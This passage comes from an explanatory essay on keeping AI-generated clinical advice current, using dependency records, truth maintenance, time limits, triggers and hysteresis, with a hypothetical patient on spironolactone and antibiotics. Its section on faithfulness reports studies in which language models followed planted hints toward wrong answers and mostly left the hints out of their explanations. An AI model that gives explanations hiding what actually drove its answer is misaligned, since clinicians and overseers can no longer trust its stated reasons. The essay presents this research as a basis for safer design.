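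Adding a second recipient doesn't necessarily make follow-up safer. AuntMinnie's *Some critical alerts for imaging tests are ignored, study shows* reports on 92 alerts about abnormal scans that doctors failed to follow up in time. At least two physicians had received 53 of them, and the odds of a failure were about twice as high with two recipients as with one. The researchers suspected that each recipient thought the other was responsible. The study was observational, however, and patients with several doctors may be harder to keep track of.

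Shared work can also fail because people duplicate it. *An Interprofessional Initiative to Address Tests Pending at Discharge* (Vepraskas, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at a children's hospital in Wisconsin in which nurse case managers took over the simpler pending results. Physicians kept checking these results, usually before the case managers did, even after the hospital stopped sending them to physicians. The hospital ended the pilot after six months. Handing over the easy results had saved physicians little time, and the case managers were too busy to take on the hard ones. Whoever owns a task needs enough time to do it, and their colleagues need to trust that they will.

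### Storing the reasons for a conclusion

Naming an owner settles who acts on the culture report, but software still has to work out that the report concerns advice B. Jon Doyle introduced a method for this at MIT in the 1970s. His *truth maintenance system* stores the reasons for each conclusion and retracts the conclusion when its reasons fail. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes the basic operation as attaching a justification to a fact, so that when one belief changes, the program can find and recheck every belief that depends on it. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) gives the full account.

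Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, later gave a simplified version of the mathematics. Each reason has three parts, written (*I*, *O*, *c*). *c* is the conclusion, *I* lists the things that must hold, and *O* lists the things that must not. The program accepts *c* if, for at least one stored reason,

every item in *I* holds, and no item in *O* holds.

The two pieces of advice for the invented patient fit this form:

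- Advice A: *I* = {she takes spironolactone; her latest potassium is above 5.5}, *O* = {}, *c* = withhold spironolactone.
- Advice B: *I* = {she has signs of a urinary infection; she is on this antibiotic}, *O* = {the culture shows resistance}, *c* = continue the antibiotic.

On day 2, the new potassium of 4.6 makes an item in advice A's *I* false, so the program retracts the advice. On day 4, the culture report makes the item in advice B's *O* true, so the program retracts that advice too. Ordinary deductive logic has nothing like *O*, because adding a fact to a valid argument never removes its conclusion. Medical plans made before a test result arrives need *O* because they depend partly on something not having been found yet.

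A conclusion can have more than one reason, and it remains valid as long as at least one of them holds. Suppose the patient's kidneys had also begun to fail on day 1 and a doctor had recorded that as a second reason to withhold spironolactone. When her potassium came down, the program would drop the first reason and keep the advice. A simpler rule that cancelled the advice whenever her potassium was below 5.5 would have put her in danger.

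Doyle also requires every chain of reasons to end in basic facts and forbids circular ones. Circular reasons arise easily in hospital records. A medication list may show spironolactone as on hold "per discharge summary" while the summary shows it as on hold "per medication list". Because each entry supports the other, the hold could last for years. Under Doyle's rule, both entries must trace back to the potassium of 5.8, and both lose their support when it no longer applies.

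de Kleer (1986), in *An assumption-based TMS*, extended the method by keeping track of sets of assumptions as well as individual reasons. A program can then hold conclusions that follow from different assumptions side by side. On day 0 it could store "continue the antibiotic" under the assumption that the bacteria are sensitive and "change the antibiotic" under the assumption that they are resistant. When the culture comes back, the second plan is already there for a doctor to look at.

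Retracting a conclusion does not establish the opposite. When the program retracts "withhold spironolactone", it has no recorded reason to restart the drug. The program should also keep what it retracts. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to the memories of AI systems, points out that an outdated record is still the right answer to a question about the past. For example, a doctor asking why the patient missed two days of spironolactone needs to see advice A as it stood on day 0.

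The method does not handle results that never arrive. If the laboratory loses the urine sample, the condition "the culture shows resistance" never becomes true, and advice B stands indefinitely. The program cannot distinguish a lost sample from a culture that is still growing, so the record needs a date by which the result should be back.

### The record for advice B

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents (2026)* recommends that AI systems store the source, object, version and reason behind each claim, along with any checks that earlier revisions left unfinished. The version matters in hospitals because laboratories sometimes amend a report after sending it, and advice based on the first version then needs to be reviewed. A hospital recommendation also needs an owner and a time limit. The full record for advice B on day 0 might look like this, using invented names and times.

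| Field | Entry on day 0 |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Continue the current antibiotic |
| Facts used, with times | Symptoms of urinary infection (10:00); urine test suggesting infection (10:30); antibiotic started (11:00) |
| Assumptions | The bacteria are sensitive to this antibiotic |
| Pending results that could reverse it | Urine culture, taken at 10:15 and due by day 4, if it shows resistant bacteria or no bacteria |
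| Owner | Dr. Reyes, who ordered the culture; backup Dr. Lund |
| Time limit | End of day 4 |
| Triggers | Culture report with antibiotic sensitivities; new fever; new drug allergy; discharge |

On day 2 the potassium result of 4.6 comes in. Potassium is in advice A's record, so the software withdraws advice A and notifies its owner. It leaves advice B alone because potassium isn't in that record, whereas a version check would have reopened both.

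The laboratory may also send an interim report around this time, showing that bacteria are growing but not yet which drugs stop them. In the Wisconsin pilot, 1,102 results produced 1,567 messages, partly because the laboratory updated cultures every day until they were final. The trigger recorded for advice B is the report with sensitivities, so the interim report doesn't need to interrupt anyone.

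Discharge on day 3 triggers a check of the record. The software finds that the facts still hold and the culture is still pending, and it copies three things into the discharge summary: the test, what its result could change and who will act on it. Dr. Reyes remains responsible for acting on the result unless the family doctor explicitly agrees to take over.

On day 4 the culture shows resistance, which removes the only reason for advice B. The software marks the advice as withdrawn in the hospital note and on the electronic medication list, but it can't update the printed list in the patient's kitchen, so someone has to call her. The software sends the result to Dr. Reyes, and then to Dr. Lund if Dr. Reyes doesn't take it on within a set time. If it went to both at once, each could assume the other was handling it. Dr. Reyes phones the patient, prescribes another antibiotic and records that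 she has done so. The software closes the item only after she records this, because sending a message doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In the trial's email group, about 39 percent of actionable results had no documented action.

If the sample had gone missing, the time limit would have expired at the end of day 4, prompting Dr. Reyes to find out why.

### What a test on AI agents found

No hospital study has yet tested a record like this on AI advice, but researchers have tried the idea on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent long simulated conversations in which it verified items such as software libraries, remembered which had passed, and later published them on request. A library might depend on an AI model, which in turn depended on a digital signing key. Many conversations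 later, the user would mention that the key had been revoked, without mentioning the library.

An agent that remembered only separate facts published 62 percent of the items that had failed because of something they relied on, even though every memory it used had been true when stored. The error rate rose from 55 percent when the failure was one step away to 71 percent when it was three or more steps away. The researchers' system, Tether, records the exact items each verdict depends on. If anything a verdict depends on has failed, Tether marks the verdict as unsettled before the agent sees it. With Tether, the agent published 0.3 percent of the failed items and made 37 percent fewer checks than an agent that verified everything each time.

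Giving the agent more to read was a poor substitute for recording dependencies. Even when the agent had access to the entire memory during both writing and reading, it published 25 percent of the failing items. A hospital can't assume that a language model with access to the full chart will detect that a new result undermines an old note.

Wang and colleagues also tried discarding every earlier verdict whenever anything failed, which resembles a version check. This was as safe as Tether but required 32 percent more checks, in a test where the failures came late and close together. In a hospital, where results arrive all day, such a rule would soon mean checking everything. Tether also includes a small version check, which reopens a verdict whenever something the verdict relies on gets a newer version. This check caused all of Tether's needless withdrawals, which affected 9.6 percent of the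 verdicts that were still sound.

Medicine is less clear-cut than the simulated worlds, where an item passed only if everything beneath it passed. Doctors weigh a slightly high potassium against the benefit of the drug, so a result of 5.4 doesn't make "withhold spironolactone" plainly false the way a revoked key invalidates a signature.

### Dependencies that nobody recorded

Tether's results depended on the links being complete. In most of the tests, the user stated what an item relied on in the same conversation in which the agent verified it, and the system captured nearly every link. When the user supplied that information in an earlier conversation, the system captured 84 percent of the links, and the agent published 9.4 percent of the failing items. When the user supplied it afterwards, the system captured 66 percent of the links, and the agent published 22.1 percent of the failing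 items. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when every link in the item's chain was in place, and 40 of 81 when one was missing.

The same thing could easily happen on a ward. An AI system may write its advice in the morning, before a nurse sends off the culture in the afternoon. Unless the culture is then added to the advice's record, the report on day 4 won't cause the advice to be withdrawn. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent should still verify everything if its links are incomplete and even a single failure would be unacceptable.

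Other dependencies are missing because nobody thought of them. The record for advice B above does not include the patient's kidney function. Many antibiotics need a lower dose when the kidneys are failing, as in the Dutch rule for meropenem, so a bad kidney result on day 2 could mean the dose is unsafe without setting off any trigger in the record. Doyle's method would not catch this, because the program uses only the reasons someone has stored and cannot interpret them. A time limit gives some protection, since it forces a review even when no recorded fact has changed.

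A language model's account of what its advice depends on may not match what would change the advice. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested this with six models and 150 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Each model answered and named the clinical concepts behind its answer, then answered again as those concepts were deleted from the question one at a time. Only 23.3 percent of the deletions changed the answer. When the same model was asked the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped very little, though some of the differences may be different wording for the same idea.

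*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Blanking out the part of the question behind one step of the model's stated reasoning changed the answer about 10 percent of the time.

These percentages may understate the quality of the models' reasons. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a sound answer should survive the loss of one because, in Doyle's terms, the conclusion keeps its other reasons. Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed correct answers less often than wrong ones. They take this as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts, but the remaining clues could also explain it. Deleting a fact also differs from changing it. Still recommending that spironolactone be withheld may be cautious when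 the potassium is missing, but it is wrong when the potassium is 4.6.

In another experiment, more troubling for a dependency record, Afolabi and colleagues added to each question a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 74 to 85 percent of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half the cases. A chart contains many similar hints, such as a colleague's tentative diagnosis in yesterday's note. If the model relies on it without listing it in the record, and the colleague drops the diagnosis on day 2, the model's advice will stay in place.

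Listing a fact that the advice didn't depend on leads to an unnecessary recheck, but if a fact it did depend on is left out, the advice can stay in use after that fact changes. When Wang and colleagues added false links to Tether's records, the only effect was extra checks, as long as the agent was free to make them. When they randomly removed 10 percent of the real links, the agent published 10.5 percent of the failing items.

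It therefore makes sense to combine a model's stated reasons with other sources of dependencies. Clinicians can write a standard list for each common kind of advice, so that the record for every antibiotic recommendation includes kidney function, allergies and pending cultures, whether or not the model mentions them. Software can also log which parts of the chart the model retrieved, which would catch the colleague's tentative diagnosis. The log is little use if the model reads the whole chart every time, because then every new entry counts as a change. The combined list will be longer than necessary, but that is acceptable if the software alerts staff only when a re-evaluation changes the advice.

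## Setting a time limit

In the invented record for advice B, the time limit fell at the end of day 4 because the laboratory's report was due by then. No particular result was pending for advice A, so the chart has no obvious date for its limit. Hospitals and air traffic controllers already put expiry times on orders, samples and permissions. Their rules set the length in several ways and differ widely on what should happen when the time is up.

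### Limits already in use

Some of the shortest time limits in American hospitals apply to restraint and seclusion. eCFR's *§ 482.13 Condition of participation*, the federal rule on patients' rights, limits an order to restrain or seclude a violent or self-destructive patient to four hours for an adult, two for a patient aged 9 to 17 and one for a younger child. Staff can renew the order within these limits for up to 24 hours in total. After that, a doctor or other authorized practitioner must see and assess the patient before writing a new order.

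When the order expires, staff must release the patient unless someone renews it. They must also end the restraint as early as possible, even if the order has time left. Medicare's administrators took the three time limits from 1999 hospital accreditation standards, according to Relias Media's *HCFA mandates new limits for restraint, seclusion use*. The limits seem to be based on the patient's age and the seriousness of tying someone down, not on a measurement of how long violent episodes last. When the patient is not violent, the rule lets each hospital set its own policy on renewal.

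Blood samples used for transfusion testing have a time limit because a patient's antibodies can change. Before a transfusion, a laboratory tests the patient's blood against the donor's. A patient who has recently been pregnant or received a transfusion may be producing new antibodies against foreign red cells, which could be missing from an old sample. If either happened within the previous three months, the federal rule, as reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, requires a sample less than three days old. The order for blood remains valid after the sample expires, but the laboratory needs a new sample because retesting the old one wouldn't detect antibodies that developed after it was drawn.

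This limit may be out of date. In an archived memo, the FDA wrote that it did not regard the requirement as a serious concern, that the industry standard was longer, and that it expected to change the rule. The rule still contained the three-day text in January 2025. Other evidence stays valid much longer. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, accepts a medical history and physical examination from up to 30 days before admission.

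Doctors often don't reconsider their first choice of antibiotic when more results arrive. CDC's *The Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2019), the national guidance for American hospitals, describes one remedy, the *antibiotic timeout*. The treating team reviews whether the patient still needs the drug and whether it is the right one. Teams commonly do this 48 to 72 hours into treatment. By then, according to Michigan HMS's *Antibiotic Time-Out Checklist*, many test results are back and the patient has probably improved or worsened.

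This limit depends on when new information is expected, and if the team skips the review, the antibiotic continues. In a trial that the CDC cites, timeouts at 48 to 72 hours led to more appropriate choices of antibiotic but did not reduce overall use. The CDC adds that nobody has established the best timing, and that experts suggest daily reviews until the team has settled the diagnosis and the length of treatment. A timeout alone would not have protected the hypothetical patient, because her culture would still have been pending at a review on day 2 or 3, or at discharge, when the Michigan checklist also advises one.

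Aviation has a stricter kind of limit. A pilot flying on instruments needs a *clearance*, a controller's permission to fly a given route. The FAA's *Chapter 5. Air Traffic Procedures* describes the *clearance void time*, which a controller may add at an airport without a control tower. After that time, the pilot may not take off on that clearance. In an example from Flying's *Is Busting a Void Time A BIG Deal?*, the controller gives the time as 16:20, makes the clearance void at 16:30, and tells a pilot who has not left by then to report by 16:40. How long the clearance lasts depends on other traffic, because the controller has to keep aircraft apart.

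Under the FAA's *Chapter 4. IFR*, whoever gives a pilot a void time as a clock time must also give a time check, so that both use the same time. The pilot therefore knows from the start when the permission will end. A pilot who misses the void time must tell the controllers as soon as possible. If they hear nothing within 30 minutes of it, they treat the aircraft as overdue and start search and rescue, whereas a missed antibiotic timeout triggers no such response.

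### Calculating how often to check

None of these rules states a measured rate at which the order, sample or permission goes out of date. Where a hospital has such a rate, it can calculate a limit. At a constant rate of λ per day, the share of advice still right after *t* days is e^(−λ*t*), as before. If someone checks the advice every *T* days and corrects it when necessary, the share of the time it is right is the average of that curve from one check to the next:

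(1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, used this formula for stored copies of web pages, which become outdated when the original page changes. They tested their analysis on data collected from 270 websites over more than four months. For the Dutch potassium alerts, λ was about 0.58. At that rate, advice like A would be right 85 percent of the time if checked every 14 hours, 76 percent if checked daily and 47 percent if checked every three days, the outer limit of the antibiotic timeout.

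More frequent checks always make advice fresher, so choosing *T* also requires a price for checking. Let *c* be the cost of one check and *h* the cost of leaving stale advice in place for a day. Checking every *T* days costs *c*/*T* per day. If *T* is short, the advice lapses between two checks with a probability of about λ*T*. On average it lapses halfway through the interval, so it is stale for about λ*T*/2 of the time. The total cost per day is therefore roughly

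*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

As *T* grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, which happens when

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*h*))

For advice A, suppose that a day of stale advice is as bad as having to make ten checks, so *c* = 1 and *h* = 10. Then *T* = √(2/5.8) = 0.59 days, or about 14 hours.

The approximation overstates how much advice is stale when λ*T* is not small. The exact version replaces λ*T*/2 with 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*), and the best interval then satisfies

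1 − (1 + λ*T*)e^(−λ*T*) = λ*c*/*h*

This equation has no simple solution for *T*, but a spreadsheet can solve it numerically. The table gives both answers for potassium advice, with λ = 0.58.

| Cost of a check (*c*) | Cost of a stale day (*h*) | Approximate interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 7 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 1 | 10 | 14 hours | 16 hours |
| 4 | 10 | 28 hours | 38 hours |
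| 1 | 1 | 45 hours | 81 hours |
| 1 | 0.5 | 63 hours | Never check |

Making stale advice four times as harmful roughly halves the interval. Making a check four times as expensive doubles the interval in the approximation and more than doubles it in the exact version. In the last row, the approximation gives a plausible interval, but the right answer is not to check at all. Once λ*c*/*h* reaches 1, the advice goes stale so soon after each check that checking costs more than the harm it prevents.

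Cho and Garcia-Molina found the same effect when they divided five daily visits among five pages that changed between one and five times a day. The best plan gave no visits to the page that changed most often. A hospital shouldn't respond by leaving advice about a fast-changing measurement in the chart unchecked. It can let the advice expire almost at once, or show staff the live measurement instead.

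Advice A doesn't need a check at exactly 16 hours. By the exact formula, checking every 24 hours is only 6 percent worse than checking at the best interval, though checking every 48 hours is 43 percent worse. The uncertainty about λ also has a limited effect, because the missing Dutch data left the half-life anywhere between 1.0 and 1.9 days, which moves the approximate answer only between 13 and 18 hours. The next morning's blood test is therefore a sensible time limit for advice A, and an earlier check would probably find only the old reading of 5.8.

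The values of *c* and *h* are guesses, but a hospital can work out what its current routine implies about them. Rechecking potassium advice once a day is best, by the exact formula, if the harm from a day of stale advice is about equal to the cost of five checks. If a ward's doctors think the harm is much greater than that, the ward is checking too rarely. The cost of a check also depends on who does it. If software can do it for a thousandth of what a pharmacist's review costs, the best interval for advice A falls from 14 hours to 27 minutes, provided new data arrive that often.

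Advice B is unlikely to lapse before the culture report arrives but has a substantial chance of lapsing that day, so a constant rate describes it poorly. Checks spaced evenly over the four days would mostly find no change, so the time limit should fall when the result is due. Potassium advice seems to lapse more slowly after the first few days, so a hospital could recheck it the next morning and then at longer intervals.

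Time limits can also be longer when something else catches most of the changes. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 53 percent of major search engines' traffic goes to revisiting pages that have not changed. Its method combines scheduled visits with signals from websites that a page may have changed. In a hospital, triggers would serve as those signals. If they caught 90 percent of the lapses in advice A, the rate of uncaught lapses would be 0.058 a day, and the interval would increase from 14 hours to about 45.

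### What software can do when the limit passes

Expired advice may still be right. At a rate of 0.58 a day, about two-thirds of potassium advice would still hold after 16 hours. Software therefore has to handle advice that is probably right but unconfirmed. It can hide the advice, mark it as expired, block people from acting on it, or re-evaluate it automatically.

Hiding expired advice keeps people from following it, but may also remove a warning that still applies. If the invented patient's potassium were still 5.8 when advice A disappeared, a doctor opening the order screen would see no warning against restarting spironolactone. Hiding is safer once the software has a record that the advice was carried out, for instance that a nurse has drawn the recommended blood test.

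Marking advice as expired preserves the advice and its reason. The label might read "Expired: potassium was 5.8 on day 0, check the latest result." This only works if somebody looks at the label, and clinicians lose track even of devices attached to their own patients. *Written reminders can reduce the length of time patients have urinary catheters*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that over a third of attending physicians do not know that their patients have a urinary catheter. A written reminder to doctors and nurses can shorten the average time catheters stay in.

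The clearance void time uses blocking, which works in aviation because an aircraft that has not taken off is safe where it is. In a hospital, the delay may harm the patient. If an AI system recommended antibiotics for sepsis seven hours ago and nobody has given them, the advice needs to be rechecked, but the patient may also need the drug immediately. A block should therefore come with a quick way to get a new check, preferably on the same screen.

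Automatic re-evaluation requires the least work from staff. The software renews the advice if it still holds and withdraws it otherwise. But the software may renew advice without any new data. If nobody has repeated the potassium test, the software reads the same 5.8, gives the same advice and puts today's date on it. The advice then looks new, although the result behind it is a day older. The blood-bank rule prevents this by counting from when the sample was taken, regardless of when the laboratory runs the test. The limit on AI advice should likewise run from the time of the blood sample or examination it is based on. If that information is too old, the software should request new information instead of renewing the advice.

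### When expiry stops the treatment

An *automatic stop order* goes further than these measures because it ends the treatment unless someone renews it. The CDC lists such orders as an option for certain antibiotics, especially those that surgeons use to prevent infection during an operation. In that case the doctor knows in advance when the course should end, so the order only carries out an existing plan.

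Researchers have studied stop orders for urinary catheters more closely. A catheter carries a risk of infection for as long as it stays in, and staff easily forget to remove it. Loeb, Hunt and O'Halloran (2008), in *Stop Orders to Reduce Inappropriate Urinary Catheterization in Hospitalized Patients*, randomly assigned 692 patients to usual care or to a prewritten order to remove the catheter unless the patient had one of a list of accepted reasons for it. On average, patients with the stop order had a catheter for 1.3 fewer days in total and 1.7 fewer days without a good reason.

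The effect on the patients' health was less clear. Urinary infections occurred in 19.0 percent of the stop-order group and 20.2 percent of the usual-care group, and staff had to reinsert a catheter in 8.6 percent and 7.0 percent, respectively. Chance could explain either difference, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful reduction in infections or a modest rise in reinsertions.

Pooled results from studies of catheter reminders and stop orders are more encouraging. Infections per day of catheter use fell by 52 percent, catheters stayed in for 2.6 fewer days, and reinsertion was about as common as in the comparison groups. The reduction in catheter time was statistically significant only for stop orders, but that doesn't show they work better, because reminders had a larger average effect that varied more from study to study.

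The order that Loeb and colleagues tested combined a condition check with a default of removal, so it was also not a pure time limit. Staff removed the catheter only if the reasons for it had gone. In a far larger trial in New York, catheter orders in one group expired after 48 hours unless someone took action, while those in the other group had no expiry, according to the registry details on Syfrah. BiotechHunter's *Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Catheter Associated Urinary Tract Infections* lists 79,369 participants and a completion date of April 2023. The investigators do not appear to have published the results.

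The same default can interrupt drugs that patients still need. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) described this in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*. At the American teaching hospital they studied, approval for certain antibiotics generally lasted three days. Pharmacy staff put reminder stickers on the paper charts, but the junior doctors who had to request renewal worked mostly from the computer and missed them. Some patients then had unintended gaps in their treatment. The evidence comes largely from staff interviews and a survey, so it shows how the failure happens more reliably than how often.

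Catheters are a forgiving case because a nurse can usually put one back. A missed dose of an epilepsy drug may cause a seizure before anyone notices the gap. Let *p* be the chance that the patient still needs the treatment when the limit passes, *a* the harm of wrongly stopping it and *b* the harm of wrongly continuing it. With nobody available to decide, stopping causes an expected harm of *pa*, and continuing causes (1 − *p*)*b*. Stopping is the better default only if

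*p* < *b*/(*a* + *b*)

If wrongly stopping a drug is nine times as harmful as wrongly continuing it, the software should stop it only when the chance that the patient still needs it is below 10 percent. The chance will rarely be that low for a treatment that a doctor started two or three days ago for a good reason. Many forgotten catheters might qualify for removal, because wrongly removing one usually does little harm.

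### Defaults for starting, continuing and stopping

The right default depends on the recommended action and whether people have already taken it. No trial appears to have compared defaults for AI advice, so the defaults below are based on the reasoning above and on evidence from catheters and antibiotics.

| Advice | What the software does at the limit | Treatment until someone decides |
|---|---|---|
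| Start a treatment | Blocks the order until there is a new check | Not started |
| Continue a treatment | Marks the advice as expired and asks its owner for a review | Continues |
| Stop a treatment, not yet carried out | Marks the advice as expired and asks for a check before anyone stops it | Continues, unless the next dose could be dangerous |
| Withhold a treatment, already carried out | Marks the advice as expired and asks its owner whether to restart | Stays off |

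In every row, the software should first try to re-evaluate the advice using recent facts. If that settles the matter, no one needs to be involved when the time limit is reached.

Blocking expired advice works well when the advice is to start a treatment, because it usually causes only a short delay. Suppose the AI had recommended on day 2 that the invented patient restart spironolactone at a low dose, and her family doctor read this three weeks later. Her potassium and kidney function could be quite different by then, and it would be worth waiting for a new blood test to find out. Emergencies need an exception. For suspected sepsis, the software should show that the advice has expired but let the doctor order the antibiotic at once.

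When the advice is to continue a treatment, an automatic stop makes sense if the doctor set the end date in advance, as with antibiotics for surgery, or if a mistaken stop is easy to correct. Otherwise the treatment should continue while someone reviews it. If advice B reached its time limit with no culture report, the software should not stop the antibiotic, because the patient probably still has an infection and the missing report is not evidence that she doesn't.

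Advice to stop a drug needs more care because either giving or withholding the drug during the wait can be dangerous. If nobody has acted on advice A when it expires, the nurse should withhold the next dose of spironolactone until someone checks the potassium, since another tablet could raise a level that is already high. Delaying the dose by a few hours would do the patient little harm. Many other drugs, including those for epilepsy, are usually safer to continue during the check.

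Once the team has withheld spironolactone, it should not restart automatically when the time limit ends, because restarting it needs a new decision. But if nobody answers the request for a decision, leaving the drug off by default recreates the original danger. Air traffic controllers set a second deadline when a pilot doesn't respond, and a hospital can do the same. If the owner of advice A has not decided by a set time, the question should pass to the named backup and stay open until one of them records an answer.

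## Choosing the events that trigger a new check

A time limit doesn't adjust to what happens before it runs out. If a blood test at noon shows that the invented patient's potassium is back to normal, a limit set for the next morning leaves advice A in force for most of a day. A shorter limit would help, but most of the added checks would find nothing new. A hospital can instead have its software recheck the advice when certain events occur, but it must then choose which events trigger a check.

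### Event-triggered control

Engineers face the same choice with machines. A digital controller, such as the one that keeps a drone level, traditionally measures the machine and works out a correction at fixed intervals. In a 2007 paper, *Event-Triggered Real-Time Scheduling of Stabilizing Control Tasks*, the control theorist Paulo Tabuada proposed recomputing the correction only when the machine had moved far enough from the state the controller last acted on. Heemels, Johansson and Tabuada explained the approach in a 2012 tutorial, *An Introduction to Event-Triggered and Self-Triggered Control*.

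Let *x*(*t*) be the machine's distance from its target now, and *x*(*t*ₖ) its distance when the controller last acted. The controller recomputes when

|*x*(*t*ₖ) − *x*(*t*)| ≥ σ|*x*(*t*)|

where σ is a small fraction. If σ is 0.1, a machine ten units off target can move by about one unit before the next computation, and a machine one unit off can move by about a tenth of a unit. The left-hand side is zero just after each computation and takes time to grow. For a broad class of systems, Tabuada proved that this time never falls below a fixed minimum, so the computations cannot pile up without limit.

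Noise weakens that guarantee. Close to the target the right-hand side is almost zero, so even a tiny sensor error sets off a computation. Designers can use a fixed margin δ instead and impose a minimum gap τ, so that the controller recomputes only when

|*x*(*t*ₖ) − *x*(*t*)| ≥ δ and *t* − *t*ₖ ≥ τ

More frequent checks do not always give better control, because shorter intervals magnify the effects of sensor noise and rounding (Tabuada, 2012, *Is it About Time for Control*).

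### Event, condition and action

With a margin of 0.5 for potassium, the rule would trigger a new check once a reading differs by 0.5 or more from the one behind the current advice. Each new reading has to be compared with that one, not with the previous day's. If potassium rises from 4.6 to 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 on successive mornings, it never changes by more than 0.2 in a day, but the last reading is 0.6 above the one the doctors acted on.

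How far a value has moved is still a poor guide, on its own, to whether advice holds. A fall from 5.8 to 5.4 is too small to trigger a check, although it takes the patient below the 5.5 in advice A. A fall from 4.6 to 4.0 triggers a check but doesn't affect advice A. Hospital software therefore needs the advice's dependency record, which lists the facts the advice depends on. Database designers write such rules in three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to test, and an action to take if the condition is true.

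| Event | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| New potassium result | Advice A is in force and potassium no longer justifies it | Re-evaluate advice A |
| Culture report with antibiotic sensitivities | The bacteria resist her current antibiotic | Withdraw advice B |
| New drug allergy recorded | The allergy covers her current antibiotic | Withdraw advice B |
| Discharge order | Any advice still depends on a pending result | Copy the test and its owner into the discharge summary |

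The condition filters out most events before anyone hears of them.

In a hospital, the minimum gap between checks should only delay a check, never cancel it, and a dangerous value should override the gap. A morning blood sample may produce a dozen results within a few minutes, and it makes sense to wait for them all and re-evaluate once. But if a potassium of 6.8 arrives ten minutes after the last check, the software should run a new check immediately.

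### Two thresholds instead of one

Advice A applies only while potassium is above 5.5. This rule works when potassium drops from 5.8 to 4.6, but some patients' levels stay close to 5.5. The readings below are invented.

| Morning | Potassium | One threshold: above 5.5 | Two thresholds: give above 5.5, withdraw at 5.0 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 2 | 5.4 | No advice | Withhold |
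| 3 | 5.6 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 4 | 5.3 | No advice | Withhold |
| 5 | 5.6 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 6 | 4.9 | No advice | No advice |

With one threshold, the advice changes five times after the first morning, and with two it changes once. The extra changes could do harm, because a doctor might restart spironolactone each time the advice lapsed, and the drug could push potassium back over 5.5. The changes in advice would then help cause the readings that make it change again.

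Some of the movement in potassium readings would be noise. For example, blood cells that break in the sample tube release potassium, which makes a reading too high. Suppose a patient's true level is steady at 5.5 and readings scatter around it with an assumed standard deviation of 0.2. Two successive readings would fall on opposite sides of a single threshold of 5.5 about half the time, but only about one reading in 100 would be as low as 5.0.

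Engineers call this arrangement *hysteresis*. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 instead of switching back and forth at 20. Drug labels use hysteresis too. For patients with kidney disease and diabetes, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025) for Kerendia (finerenone, a newer relative of spironolactone) tells doctors to withhold the drug when potassium is above 5.5 and restart it at a low dose when potassium is 5.0 or below.

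The same label's instructions for heart failure are less uniform. A patient on the lowest dose stops the drug when potassium reaches 5.5 and can restart at anything under 5.5, which leaves no gap. At 6.0 or above, patients on every dose stop and can restart below 5.5, but if repeated readings are 5.5 or higher, they must wait until potassium is below 5.0. The gap is therefore wider for patients whose potassium has stayed high. The invented patient's doctors could copy the form of the rule but not its numbers, which apply to finerenone and, in heart failure, only to patients whose hearts pump better than hers.

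A second threshold has drawbacks. If a patient's potassium settles at 5.2, it never falls far enough to end the advice to withhold her drug, and she could stay off a drug that prolongs her life. When the time limit on that advice runs out, a doctor must therefore decide whether 5.2 is low enough. The software must also store which advice is in force, because a reading of 5.3 means the drug should still be withheld if the patient was at 5.8 yesterday, but requires no change if she was at 4.9. A language model given only today's result cannot distinguish these cases.

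### Any change, or only changes that matter

Version checks, which react to any change in the record, are simpler to build than condition checks, and health systems already use them for another purpose. The NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API* describes how programs update records on Spine, the NHS's national system. A program sends the version number of the record it read, so that two programs working from the same version do not overwrite each other's changes. Version numbers suit that purpose, but a program cannot tell from them whether a change matters to a particular piece of advice.

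*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an AI agent that proposes an 80-pound refund when its limit is 100 pounds, then waits for approval. Meanwhile, somebody might correct the customer's name, lower the limit to 90 pounds, or lower it to 50, or another worker might pay the refund. Each of these changes the version of some record, but only the 50-pound limit and the other worker's payment make the proposed refund wrong.

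The system stores the conditions behind each pending action and rechecks the ones that a change could affect. It then keeps the action, updates a detail such as the name, has the agent plan again, or blocks the action. In a hospital, it would keep advice A if the patient's potassium moved from 5.8 to 5.7, update only the message if the patient changed beds, have the agent plan again if potassium was 4.6, and block an order for a drug if an allergy to that drug was newly recorded.

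The system gave the intended outcome in all 210,000 test runs. But those runs repeated only 15 cases, and the developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, so the result shows that the program follows its rules but not that the rules were complete. When Lyu and colleagues randomly deleted 1, 5 or 10 percent of the critical links, the system allowed 0.95, 5.05 and 9.97 percent of the unsafe actions, respectively. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed links from Tether's records.

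### Sixteen operations with harmful and harmless changes

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of each way of checking. The researchers wrote sixteen operations of the sort that software agents carry out in a data center, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone access. Each operation had a list of conditions that made it safe. A second program then changed something just before the operation took effect, which sometimes made the operation unsafe.

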